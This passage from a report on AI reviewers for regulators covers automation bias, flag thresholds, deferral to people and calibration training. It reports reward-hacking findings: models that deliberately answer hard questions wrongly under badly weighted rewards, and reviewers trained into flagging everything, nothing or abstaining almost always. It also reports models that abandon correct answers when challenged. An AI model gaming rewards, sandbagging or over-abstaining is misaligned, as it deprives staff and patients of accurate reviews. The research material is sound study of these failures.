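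| Grades of alert | How often each grade was right | Alerts acted on | Real faults repaired, of about 29 | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Two | 88%, 29% | 16 of 16, 12 of 52 | 18 | 10 |
| Three | 88%, 50%, 18% | 16 of 16, 12 of 18, 1 of 34 | 20 | 9 |

Grading cut needless repairs by about half but did not significantly reduce the number of faults that people missed. With three grades, the students ignored almost all of the weakest alerts, which contained about six real faults.

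An agency that shows graded flags should likewise expect staff to act on the strong flags and possibly stop reading the weak ones, including any that concern a fatal defect. The AI reviewer should therefore rank flags by severity as well as probability, so that a possible fault in a sterility test doesn't end up at the bottom of the list.

Raising the threshold is another way to make people take flags seriously. *Do we really need more stages?* compared graded alarms with simple ones. Person and machine together missed the fewest faults with a simple, high-threshold alarm, even though that alarm missed more faults on its own than the others did. In the earlier comparison of two settings, staff who accept 95% of the 40 correct flags from the stricter setting B catch 38 deficiencies. To catch as many with setting A, they would have to accept at least 84% of its 45 correct flags, which may be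 too much to expect when two in three of its flags are wrong.

### Professionals who accept wrong advice

Caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance have more knowledge of their own to fall back on than students responding to alarms. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 difficult questions about the programme's rules. Some saw no advice, and the rest saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was right between 53% and 100% of the time.

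Caseworkers without advice answered 49% of the questions correctly. The best chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points and the worst by 8. The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and their opinion of it was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with a chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality.

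Gosciak and colleagues also compared right and wrong suggestions on the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong one. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often suggestions have to be right to do more good than harm, if every wrong answer is equally bad.

| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
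| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, suggestions could introduce many more errors than they could correct. This supports the earlier argument for a lower threshold for flagging the kinds of problem people tend to overlook. The exact figures are uncertain, especially those in the first row, which come from only four questions. The caseworkers also had no documents to check, and 37% of them failed a test of whether they were reading carefully.

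Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, which had wrongly marked an aneurysm on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong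 AI feedback lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points overall and by about 10 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.

Experience therefore partly protects people, but a deadline can weaken that protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, participants relied more on the AI under time pressure. An agency that shortens its review deadlines when it introduces an AI reviewer should expect more false alarms to get through.

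Having people record their own view before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Doing this for a whole application would use up most of the time the AI saves. An agency could do it only for the few sections where a mistake would be most serious, and show the flags from the start in the rest.

### Professionals who dismiss right advice

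The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly.

Breast screening provides the best figures on dismissal, because later tests show who had cancer. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists at a French hospital check first readings of 220 women's mammograms, some by an AI and some by another radiologist. In England, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of two readers with Google's AI for about 45,600 past cases. Pairs of readers then decided the cases that needed arbitration, such as those where the first reader and the AI disagreed about recalling the woman for more tests.

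| | Correct findings that survived the check | False alarms that survived the check |
|---|---|---|
| French hospital (first reader an AI or a person) | 303 of 316 (96%) | 201 of 394 (51%) |
| English centres (recalled by the first reader or the AI) | 75% | 27% |

The French radiologists dismissed few correct findings but let through half of the false ones. The English pairs dismissed a larger share of both. Which group did better depends on how the two kinds of error compare in harm. The English checks removed about 3,900 false recalls and about 117 correct ones, so they did more good than harm unless missing a cancer is more than 33 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

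An agency can put such rates into the formula for a private note. In the earlier example, one false flag in ten got past the human reviewer, which gave a threshold of about 6%. If half get past, as in the French study, the threshold is about 18%.

Errors in the AI's marks partly explain some dismissals that look like readers' mistakes. The English pairs overruled 93 correct AI recalls, including 28 for cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening and 52 for cancers that the next screening found. Warren and colleagues could check where the AI had marked the image in 84 of these cases. In 36 of them, it had not marked the cancer correctly. A reader who looked at the marked spot and saw healthy tissue had good reason to reject the finding. Similarly, an AI reviewer that correctly says a device's testing is inadequate, but cites the wrong test, will probably be overruled. In 24 other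 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the readers still overruled it.

People don't always trust AI more than they trust colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, the French radiologists' odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI as when it came from a human. They also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was (19% compared with 14%). But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower with it (81% compared with 85%). One of the researchers works for the company that sells the AI.

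Dismissing most flags can be the right response. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, staff reviewed 1,345 extra cases that an AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. About 90% of these extra checks took no longer than a routine reading. In a simulation with a higher threshold, the AI flagged 896 cases, leading to 45 recalls and the detection of 10 of the 11 cancers. The lower threshold was worthwhile only if finding one more cancer justified 449 more checks and recalling nine more women who didn't have cancer.

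### When to hand a question to a person

These results matter for deciding which questions an AI should settle itself and which it should leave to people. The simplest method is selective prediction, in which the system answers when its confidence is above a fixed cut-off and otherwise abstains. This method doesn't account for whether the person who gets the question will do any better.

Learning to defer adds that comparison. The developers train the system on past cases that record both the right answer and what a person decided. For each new case, the system then:

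1. estimates the probability of a deficiency;
2. works out the expected cost of its own best answer;
3. estimates the expected cost of a person's answer, including the person's time;
4. sends the case to the person if the person's cost is lower.

In an invented example, a miss counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 20 and a person's time as 5. The person misses 10% of deficiencies and objects to 5% of sound items.

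| | Is the labeling complete? | Does the cadaver test fit the proposed use? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a deficiency | 2% | 30% |
| Cost if the AI stays silent | 2 | 30 |
| Cost if the AI objects without a check | 19.6 | 14 |
| Cost if a person decides | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Cheapest choice | The AI stays silent | A person decides |

The second result depends on the person being good at the task. If the person missed more than about 28% of such deficiencies, letting the AI object without a check would give a better result on balance. The law may not allow that, and even where it does, giving the person more time or help would be better.

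The method assumes that the person's error rate on each kind of question is known and stays the same when the workload changes. It also usually assumes that the AI's output doesn't influence the person, which the experiments above contradict. Past decisions are a poor guide to people's error rates if nobody discovered what those people missed. Reviewers also have different strengths, so an average error rate may not be accurate for any of them.

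For these reasons, a regulator should use learning-to-defer methods to direct its staff's attention and leave the decisions to the staff. Someone should also read a random sample of the items the AI did not flag.

### Leaving the decision without changing the estimate

A human reviewer has the authority to dismiss an AI reviewer's flag but can still be wrong about the file. The AI should accept that authority, but lower its stated confidence only when it gets a reason or new evidence.

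A reviewer might dispute the bone cement flag, which the AI put at 87%. If the reviewer replies that the applicant has removed osteoporosis from the proposed use, the AI should check the amendment and withdraw the flag. If the reviewer replies that page 212 reports a test in osteoporotic bone, the AI should read that page. If the reviewer only says "I disagree", even repeatedly, the AI has no new information about the file.

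A reasonable objection to this rule is that experts are often right, so a dismissal is evidence that the flag is wrong, even if they give no reason. Of 100 flags that are each 87% likely to be correct, about 87 will be right and 13 wrong. Reviewers who behaved like the French radiologists would dismiss about 4 of the right flags and 6 of the wrong ones, so only about 36% of the dismissed flags would be right. With reviewers like the English pairs, the figure would be about 70%.

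The agency should use that information, but the AI should not merge it into its own figure. A supervisor who sees "87% from the file, dismissed by the reviewer" can weigh the two opinions separately, while one who sees only "36%" may count the reviewer's doubts twice. A dismissal without a reason is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may think the flag is wrong, think it doesn't matter, or plan to raise it by phone. Merging also requires the rates at which reviewers dismiss right and wrong flags, which have to come from the agency's own records, and a new system won't have those.

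Language models do not reliably keep to a correct answer when challenged. Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that ten models changed 46% of their answers on average after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and became less accurate. Those models are now obsolete, so current rates may be very different. But the test with the damaged register of internet standards showed a related weakness in newer models. An agency should test its AI reviewer by challenging some correct flags without giving a reason and some wrong flags with a good reason, then count how often the AI withdraws each kind. The AI should keep the correct flags and withdraw the wrong ones.

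Two AI developers have published documents about how their models should handle such disagreements. In *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to point out decisions that look mistaken while respecting the right of the person in charge to make them. It also asks Claude to voice disagreement in the conversation, or through a reporting channel opened to it by someone with the authority to do so.

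*Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary, quotes a passage on tasks that Claude declines in full or in part. Under that passage, Claude need not give its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and not secretly do worse work. For an AI reviewer, this would rule out quietly checking the rest of a file less carefully after a human reviewer dismisses its flags.

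OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, has similar guidance. Under its 2025 versions, models should express uncertainty, not change factual answers to please the user, and mention concerns but leave the choice to the user. Both documents describe what the companies intend, so an agency still has to test what the models do. An AI reviewer also can't learn from either document which dismissals a particular agency wants a supervisor to see.

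### A serious flag dismissed without a reason

Suppose the human reviewer dismisses the bone cement flag with one click and no explanation. The AI still estimates an 87% chance that the deficiency is real, and the problem could injure patients. The AI could respond in four ways.

The AI could say nothing when a human reviewer dismisses a flag. The reviewer has the authority to decide and may know something that isn't in the file. Staff who dismiss hundreds of flags a month, most of them rightly, don't want an argument about each one. But if the AI stays silent, nobody catches a wrong dismissal, because a supervisor who checks only the letters never sees dismissed flags.

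After a reviewer dismisses a flag, the AI could restate it once: "The file still has no test in osteoporotic bone. Has the applicant removed that use?" This takes the reviewer a minute and catches a slip or a misreading. Suppose a missed problem counts as 100 units of harm and a check as 1 unit of burden. If the flag still has a 36% chance of being right and one reviewer in ten reconsiders, the restatement prevents 3.6 units of harm on average, which justifies the check. A flag that started at 10% would have less than a 1% chance of being right after the same dismissal, so it would not be worth repeating. A second restatement is hard to justify even for the stronger flag, because it adds no new information and may wear down a reviewer who was right.

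**A recorded disagreement.** When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the AI could save the flag, its confidence and the dismissal in the agency's internal record. Supervisors could then sample dismissed flags to learn which kinds staff wrongly reject. The record also protects a reviewer who wrote down a good reason. But reviewers may worry about how a dismissal would look after an accident and send weak flags to applicants to be safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If dismissing a flag requires an explanation and accepting it requires only a click, more false alarms will reach applicants. The agency should ask for a short reason in both cases.

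**Escalation.** The AI could send the flag to a supervisor through a channel the agency has set up for this. A second person would then see a serious problem before the product is approved, whereas a record may go unread until afterwards. The workload would be small if the agency escalated only strong flags about major deficiencies. At the French rates, about 10 in every 100 such flags would reach the supervisor, and about 4 of those 10 would be right. However, reviewers may resent software that reports to their supervisor, and a second person may make the same mistake as the first, as the English pairs did with 93 cancers.

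For a major deficiency, the AI reviewer should restate the flag once and then record the disagreement. For a minor one, a record is enough. The AI should escalate only flags that meet criteria the agency set in advance, such as major flags above 80% that a reviewer has dismissed twice without giving a reason. It should not write to the applicant or anyone outside the agency on its own initiative. Once the supervisor has decided, the AI should not raise the matter again unless the applicant files something new that bears on it.

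## Experiments in training a model to state its confidence and respect costs

An AI reviewer that keeps its estimate at 87% after someone dismisses its flag is helpful only if about 87% of such flags are right. That depends largely on how the developer scored the model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or person scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, even if the developer didn't intend it.

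### Rewards that count only one kind of error

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, partly blame this kind of scoring for the confident falsehoods that language models produce. Most of the popular tests they examined score answers this way.

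To demonstrate the problem, they had four models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this safeguard.

An AI reviewer that gains a point for every real problem it finds, and loses nothing for a false alarm, does best by flagging everything. If it instead lost points for false alarms but not for misses, it would learn to flag nothing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained to decline unanswerable questions. When the training did not also penalize declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them and its accuracy dropped sharply.

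### A reward for honest confidence

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, penalizes the square of the gap between the stated confidence and what happened. Let *p* be the true probability that a flag is right and *q* the confidence the model states. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the flag is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

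Changing *q* doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the honest figure gives the lowest expected penalty. For a flag that is 70% likely to be right, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

The gap has to be squared. If the penalty were the size of the gap, the model would do best to state 100% for the same flag, because its expected penalty would be 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest 70%.

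A model that chooses its own answer can get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, since the expected penalty, *p*(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* is zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding one point for a right answer. If the model states its true confidence, its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

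Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, proved that the loophole reopens if the Brier penalty has more weight than the point for a right answer. If the penalty has twice the weight, an honest answer earns 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model gains by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly. In their experiments, some models trained with badly balanced rewards did this.

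A developer would need to change this reward before using it for an AI reviewer. Because *p*² is positive for any flag with some chance of being right, a model with no limit on its flags would increase its expected reward with every extra one. The developer can prevent this by having the model state a probability of deficiency for each requirement on a fixed list. The model then can't add flags or pick easy claims, so the Brier penalty is enough by itself. The *p*(1 − *p*) term also rewards further investigation, because the penalty shrinks as the evidence moves *p* towards 0 or 100%.

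### Results of training on confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model, like an AI reviewer, often had to work with incomplete information. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

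| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Right answers plus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Asking the model trained only on right answers to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 points to 34.

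The results on other tasks are less reassuring because the average error of 21 points, though half the base model's, could move a flag across both of the earlier thresholds, which were about 6% for a private note and 17% for a letter. A developer that trained an AI reviewer on device applications would have to test it again before an agency used it on drug applications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that such a reward gives the model an incentive to be calibrated but does not guarantee that it will be.

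Training can also produce confidence figures that are roughly right on average but useless for sorting flags. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained the OLMo 3 model to imitate calibrated confidence figures. In two of three training runs, it learned to state 29% confidence in about 99% of its answers. The same method worked better on a Qwen model.

Developers can choose which way a model is likely to err when it states its confidence. Tan and colleagues designed one set of rewards that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, and another that does the reverse. The trained models tended to err in the expected direction. An agency that fears missed problems can lower the threshold for flagging a deficiency, which has the same effect as making the AI reviewer overconfident but doesn't distort its stated probabilities.

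### Confidence targets

A developer can also reward the decision to answer, without asking for a probability. In an earlier version of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence target, *t*, with each question. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering has an expected score of:

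*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. They suggest targets such as 50%, 75% and 90%, for which the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

A regulator would often want a much lower target. In the earlier example, where a miss cost 100 and a false alarm 20, the threshold for a letter was 1/6, or about 17%. Using that as the target, the penalty for a wrong flag is (1/6)/(5/6), or 0.2 points, so five false alarms cancel one correct flag. A flag with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16 and is worth raising. A flag with a 10% chance has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the AI reviewer should not raise it.

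Tan and colleagues proved that a developer can build a sound reward for stated confidence from a weighted sum of confidence-target rewards over many values of *t*. A developer building a reviewer for a regulator could put most of the weight on targets between 3% and 30%, where a small error in the stated probability is most likely to change the decision.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

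If models followed stated penalties, an agency could set its threshold by writing a sentence in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 do this. All four abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored worse than a model that never answered.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that a different group of models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, barely changed their behavior. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but the models still answered nearly every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

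Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores on a set of very hard questions when penalties were high, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Applying a threshold outside the model corrects a bad decision rule but does not correct overconfident probabilities. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% and had a calibration error of 50 points.

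Moon separated the effect of the numerical target from the effect of the wording, using 12 versions of small open models. At a target of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher target. Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also responded only weakly to the target.

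These tests mostly used high targets, where the usual mistake is answering too often. At the low targets a regulator needs, a model could instead abstain too often. Moon notes that in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its stated threshold was only 10%. An AI reviewer that behaved this way would fail to flag many problems that its instructions told it to raise.

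The newest models may follow such instructions better, since the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test responded to some extent. An agency can test this by running the same files with several stated penalties and checking whether the number of flags changes as it should.

### A threshold outside the model or inside it

An agency can have the model output a calibrated probability of a deficiency and use ordinary software to compare it with a threshold. Alternatively, the developer can train the relative weight of false alarms and missed problems into the model, which then flags deficiencies without a separate threshold.

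Training a model with the ratio built in can work well. According to Moon's review of earlier work, models that were each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a trained selector answered more trivia questions than a calibrated confidence filter, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. A model that has learned how serious different errors are may also use clues that a single probability leaves out, and focus its effort where a mistake would be worst.

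Training a model to take error penalties into account can also fail completely. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small model that got 70% of its school mathematics answers right before training. The researchers gave it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. At 70% accuracy, answering and abstaining score the same on average when the penalty is 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. With four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in eight attempts out of eight. The high penalty apparently made the model stop answering before it had learned which problems were safe to answer. An AI reviewer trained with too high a penalty for false alarms could stop flagging even obvious deficiencies.

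As a compromise, Moon trained OLMo 3 to adjust its decisions to the target stated in the prompt. After training on targets of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the easier target of 30%. With four training targets, the model answered fewer questions as the target rose, as it should. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions answered at a 75% target from almost none to 93%, so an agency could undo its own threshold by editing an unrelated sentence.

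The external threshold also has a weakness, because it needs enough cases with known answers, and those cases must resemble the new ones. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the results were worse than always abstaining. In another of Moon's tests, the threshold did worse than abstaining when it had 100 labeled questions and slightly better when it had 200. An agency would probably need more than 200 for each broad type of finding, because deficiencies are rarer than wrong trivia answers.

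The external threshold is still the better choice for a regulator. If the agency decides that false alarms in one product class are twice as harmful as it thought, it can change the threshold the same day. With a built-in ratio, the vendor would have to retrain the model and the agency would have to test everything again. Applicants and courts can also examine a published threshold. If a model with a built-in ratio catches more real deficiencies in tests, the agency could use it to search for candidates and use a separate, calibrated estimate to decide which ones to show.

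### OpenAI's code reviewer

Software companies have already had to choose a threshold for an AI reviewer that people use every day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the one OpenAI trained to comment on proposed changes to computer code. They want each comment to have a high value for:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

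This is the earlier formula for a private note, but without a separate term for the chance that a false alarm gets past the person checking it.

OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that safeguards often fail because people find them impractical and stop using them, so a reviewer that finds more bugs may prevent fewer bugs if it annoys programmers. Even a correct comment, such as one about a typo in someone's private research notes, can have negative value.

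GPT-5 both caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it read the whole codebase and run code, instead of showing it only the proposed change. Training it specifically for code review helped further. An AI reviewer for a regulator would probably benefit in the same way from access to earlier submissions, the relevant guidance and software for redoing calculations.

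Users can also steer the reviewer with written instructions, which range from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. These instructions changed precision and recall in OpenAI's tests. That is consistent with the weak response to stated penalties, because Moon also found that wording had a strong effect while numbers had little. An agency that uses such instructions should measure the sensitivity and precision each one produces, rather than assume that "be cautious" matches a particular cost ratio.

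By October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one. It also doesn't measure how many problems the reviewer missed. OpenAI tested recall using only problems that people had already confirmed, so the test excluded bugs that nobody had noticed.

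Trębacz and colleagues also found that a developer should not give people the same checker it uses during training. A training checker scores code that another model writes. It can be oversensitive because no person has to read its false alarms, and it may have extra information about what the code should do. The checker that people use has to work even when intentions are unclear, and it has to keep its users' trust. A regulator's vendor could similarly use an oversensitive checker to train a model that drafts or screens documents, but should not show the checker's raw output to staff.

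### Does the preference for precision carry over?

OpenAI's formula applies to regulation better than the setting OpenAI chose. Suppose checking a comment costs 1 unit and a false alarm causes 2 more units of damage. If catching the bug saves 10 units, the comment is worth making when it is more than 25% likely to be right. If catching it saves 100, the threshold is about 3%.

Automated tests or users may find a missed bug later, and the company can usually release a correction within days. An agency that approves a faulty implant can't correct the mistake so easily once surgeons have put it into patients. Programmers who ask for fewer comments will also suffer from many of the bugs they miss, whereas agency staff who ask for fewer flags save themselves work but put patients at risk.

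OpenAI's argument about trust still applies, because a flag does no good if the human reviewer ignores it. But an agency, unlike a software company, can give staff time to check weak flags and require them to look at certain kinds. The AI reviewer could show minor findings only when it is nearly certain, and use a lower threshold for problems that could injure people. This works only if there are few enough weak flags about serious problems for staff to read them all.

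### Searching broadly, then checking each candidate

An AI reviewer can use different thresholds for searching and for reporting. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for a competing product, describes a two-stage design. Several AI agents examine a code change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A separate step then checks each candidate problem against the code's actual behavior to remove false alarms. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and attaches each to the relevant line.

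The earlier setting A, with 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms, could serve as the broad search. If the second step kept 95% of the correct flags and 30% of the false alarms, about 43 correct flags and 29 false alarms would remain. That is better on both counts than the stricter setting B, which has 40 correct flags and 30 false alarms.

This gain depends on the check providing new evidence. If the same model rereads the same passage and makes the same mistake, it may keep most of the false alarms. Software suits this kind of check because the checker can trace or run the code. In a device application, a checker can open Appendix C to see whether a "missing" report is there, or recalculate a figure from the data. It can't repeat a clinical trial, and telling whether a gap matters to the decision may still take judgment. The check also can't recover anything the search missed.

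Anthropic lets customers set the standard of proof for a finding. They can require a file and line citation for any comment about what the code does, and limit the number of minor comments per review. An agency could require a page reference for every claim about an application. It should be more careful with limits, which are sensible for minor errors such as wrong page numbers but could hide serious problems in an application that has many. It should also keep the candidate findings that the second step rejects, so that experts can check a sample for real deficiencies.

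### Twenty-one recalibrated evaluators

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attempt to fix a system that raised far too many false alarms. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, used language models to look for failures in its products' answers, such as unsafe advice or false claims. A second model did not confirm 94% of the 140,000 failures that the first models reported over six months.

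The team recalibrated 21 of these evaluators. It chose the most suitable model for each task, and it ran most evaluators several times, reporting a failure only if every run found one. It also rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear and serious cases would count as failures. It then compared the old and new versions on 2,482 test cases.

| | Flags | True | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
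| Before | 4,002 | 24 | 3,978 | 0.6% |
| After | 88 | 43 | 45 | 49% |

The old flags, at 0.6%, were not worth an analyst's time even by the 6% standard for a private note. The new version also found more real failures, possibly because the team had made some instructions stricter about the failures it cared about most. On a separate set of 570 severe, invented failures, all 21 evaluators caught every case meant for them.

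The improvement is probably real but less certain than it looks in the table. People read all 88 new flags, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 old ones, so it may have undercounted the true flags among them. The team also adjusted the evaluators on the same test cases it used to report the results. The 570 severe failures were unambiguous by design, so the perfect score doesn't show how many moderate or borderline failures the new version misses.

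Those are the cases a regulator should worry about. If a single run catches an obvious deficiency 99% of the time, all five runs will catch it about 95% of the time. For a subtle deficiency that a single run catches 60% of the time, that figure falls to 8%. Telling the reviewer to pass anything that is a matter of judgment would have a similar effect, and it would probably then pass the cadaver test in healthy bone. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the unanimity rule unsuitable for front-line moderation. They could use it because their system guides later product changes, and other safeguards act in real time.

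An agency could instead run the reviewer several times, treat any problem that at least one run reports as a candidate, and check each candidate separately. The share of runs that report the problem may help to estimate the probability that the flag is right, though the agency would have to calibrate that share like any other score.

### Learning from accepted and dismissed flags

Once staff use an AI reviewer, their decisions provide plenty of cheap training data. Anthropic puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each comment its code reviewer makes and uses the counts to tune the system. A regulator's vendor could do the same with accepted and dismissed flags, and the AI reviewer would soon learn to leave out findings that staff consider pointless.

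A model trained on these decisions learns the probability that a person will accept a flag, which may be very different from the probability that the flag is right. Of the 140 flags in setting A, reviewers who behaved like the radiologists in the French breast-screening study would accept about 43 correct flags and 48 false alarms. Reviewers like the English pairs would accept 34 correct flags and 26 false alarms, and dismiss 11 real deficiencies. The model could be perfectly calibrated to either group's decisions and still misstate the probability that a flag is right.

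The model also picks up staff habits in less obvious ways. Staff may accept a trivial flag because it takes one line to fix, and dismiss a serious one because it would reopen a finished review. If long, confident explanations persuade them, the training will favor such explanations. If one experienced reviewer handles most of the applications for infusion pumps, the model will learn that person's opinions as though they were the agency's policy.

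Blind spots are harder to correct because nobody accepts or dismisses a flag that the AI reviewer never raised, so the training data contain nothing about deficiencies that both the reviewer and the staff missed. The problem can also grow. If staff wrongly dismiss several flags about software testing, the AI reviewer raises fewer of them, staff make fewer decisions about them, and there is less evidence that could show the dismissals were mistakes.

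The decisions are still worth using if the agency records why staff made them, so that the model can learn something different from each kind of dismissal. The applicant's reply is often better evidence than the staff member's decision, since the applicant may supply the missing report or admit that no test took place. If experts re-examine a sample of the flags, their judgments should count for more in training than the original decisions. The AI reviewer can also keep showing a small random share of the flags it has learned to suppress, so that the agency continues to collect evidence about them. The agency should test each new version on deficiencies that came to light only after approval, such as the faults behind product recalls, because the model can't learn to find them from past staff decisions.

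## Records from agencies that use automated review

Agencies publish more about the time automated review saves than about its mistakes. Most of the available error rates come from trials in which the tool's developers took part, and researchers define "false positive" differently.

### Medicine dossiers in South Africa and Botswana

In 2018 the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications from its predecessor. To get through them faster, it had experts score the risk of generic medicines before review, based on features such as how well the active ingredient dissolves and how complicated the manufacturing is. Reviewers then concentrated on the risky features. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, which does the scoring with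 Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from 2024.

A "positive" result from LEXI means that it classed a dossier as high-risk, not that the dossier is deficient. Deficiencies such as an invalid test can appear in the file for a simple tablet and be absent from the file for a complicated medicine. In this trial, a miss is a high-risk dossier that LEXI classed as low-risk, which staff might then examine too lightly. A false alarm is a low-risk dossier that LEXI classed as high-risk.

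| | Assessors: high risk | Assessors: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **LEXI: high risk** | 31 | 4 (false alarms) |
| **LEXI: low risk** | 1 (miss) | 24 |

LEXI's sensitivity was therefore 96.9% (31 of 32) and its specificity 85.7% (24 of 28). Danks and colleagues report a false positive rate of 7% and a false negative rate of 2%, but they divide the errors by all 60 dossiers. By the usual definitions, the rates are 14% and 3%. Because there were so few dossiers, the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals are 84% for sensitivity and 67% for specificity.

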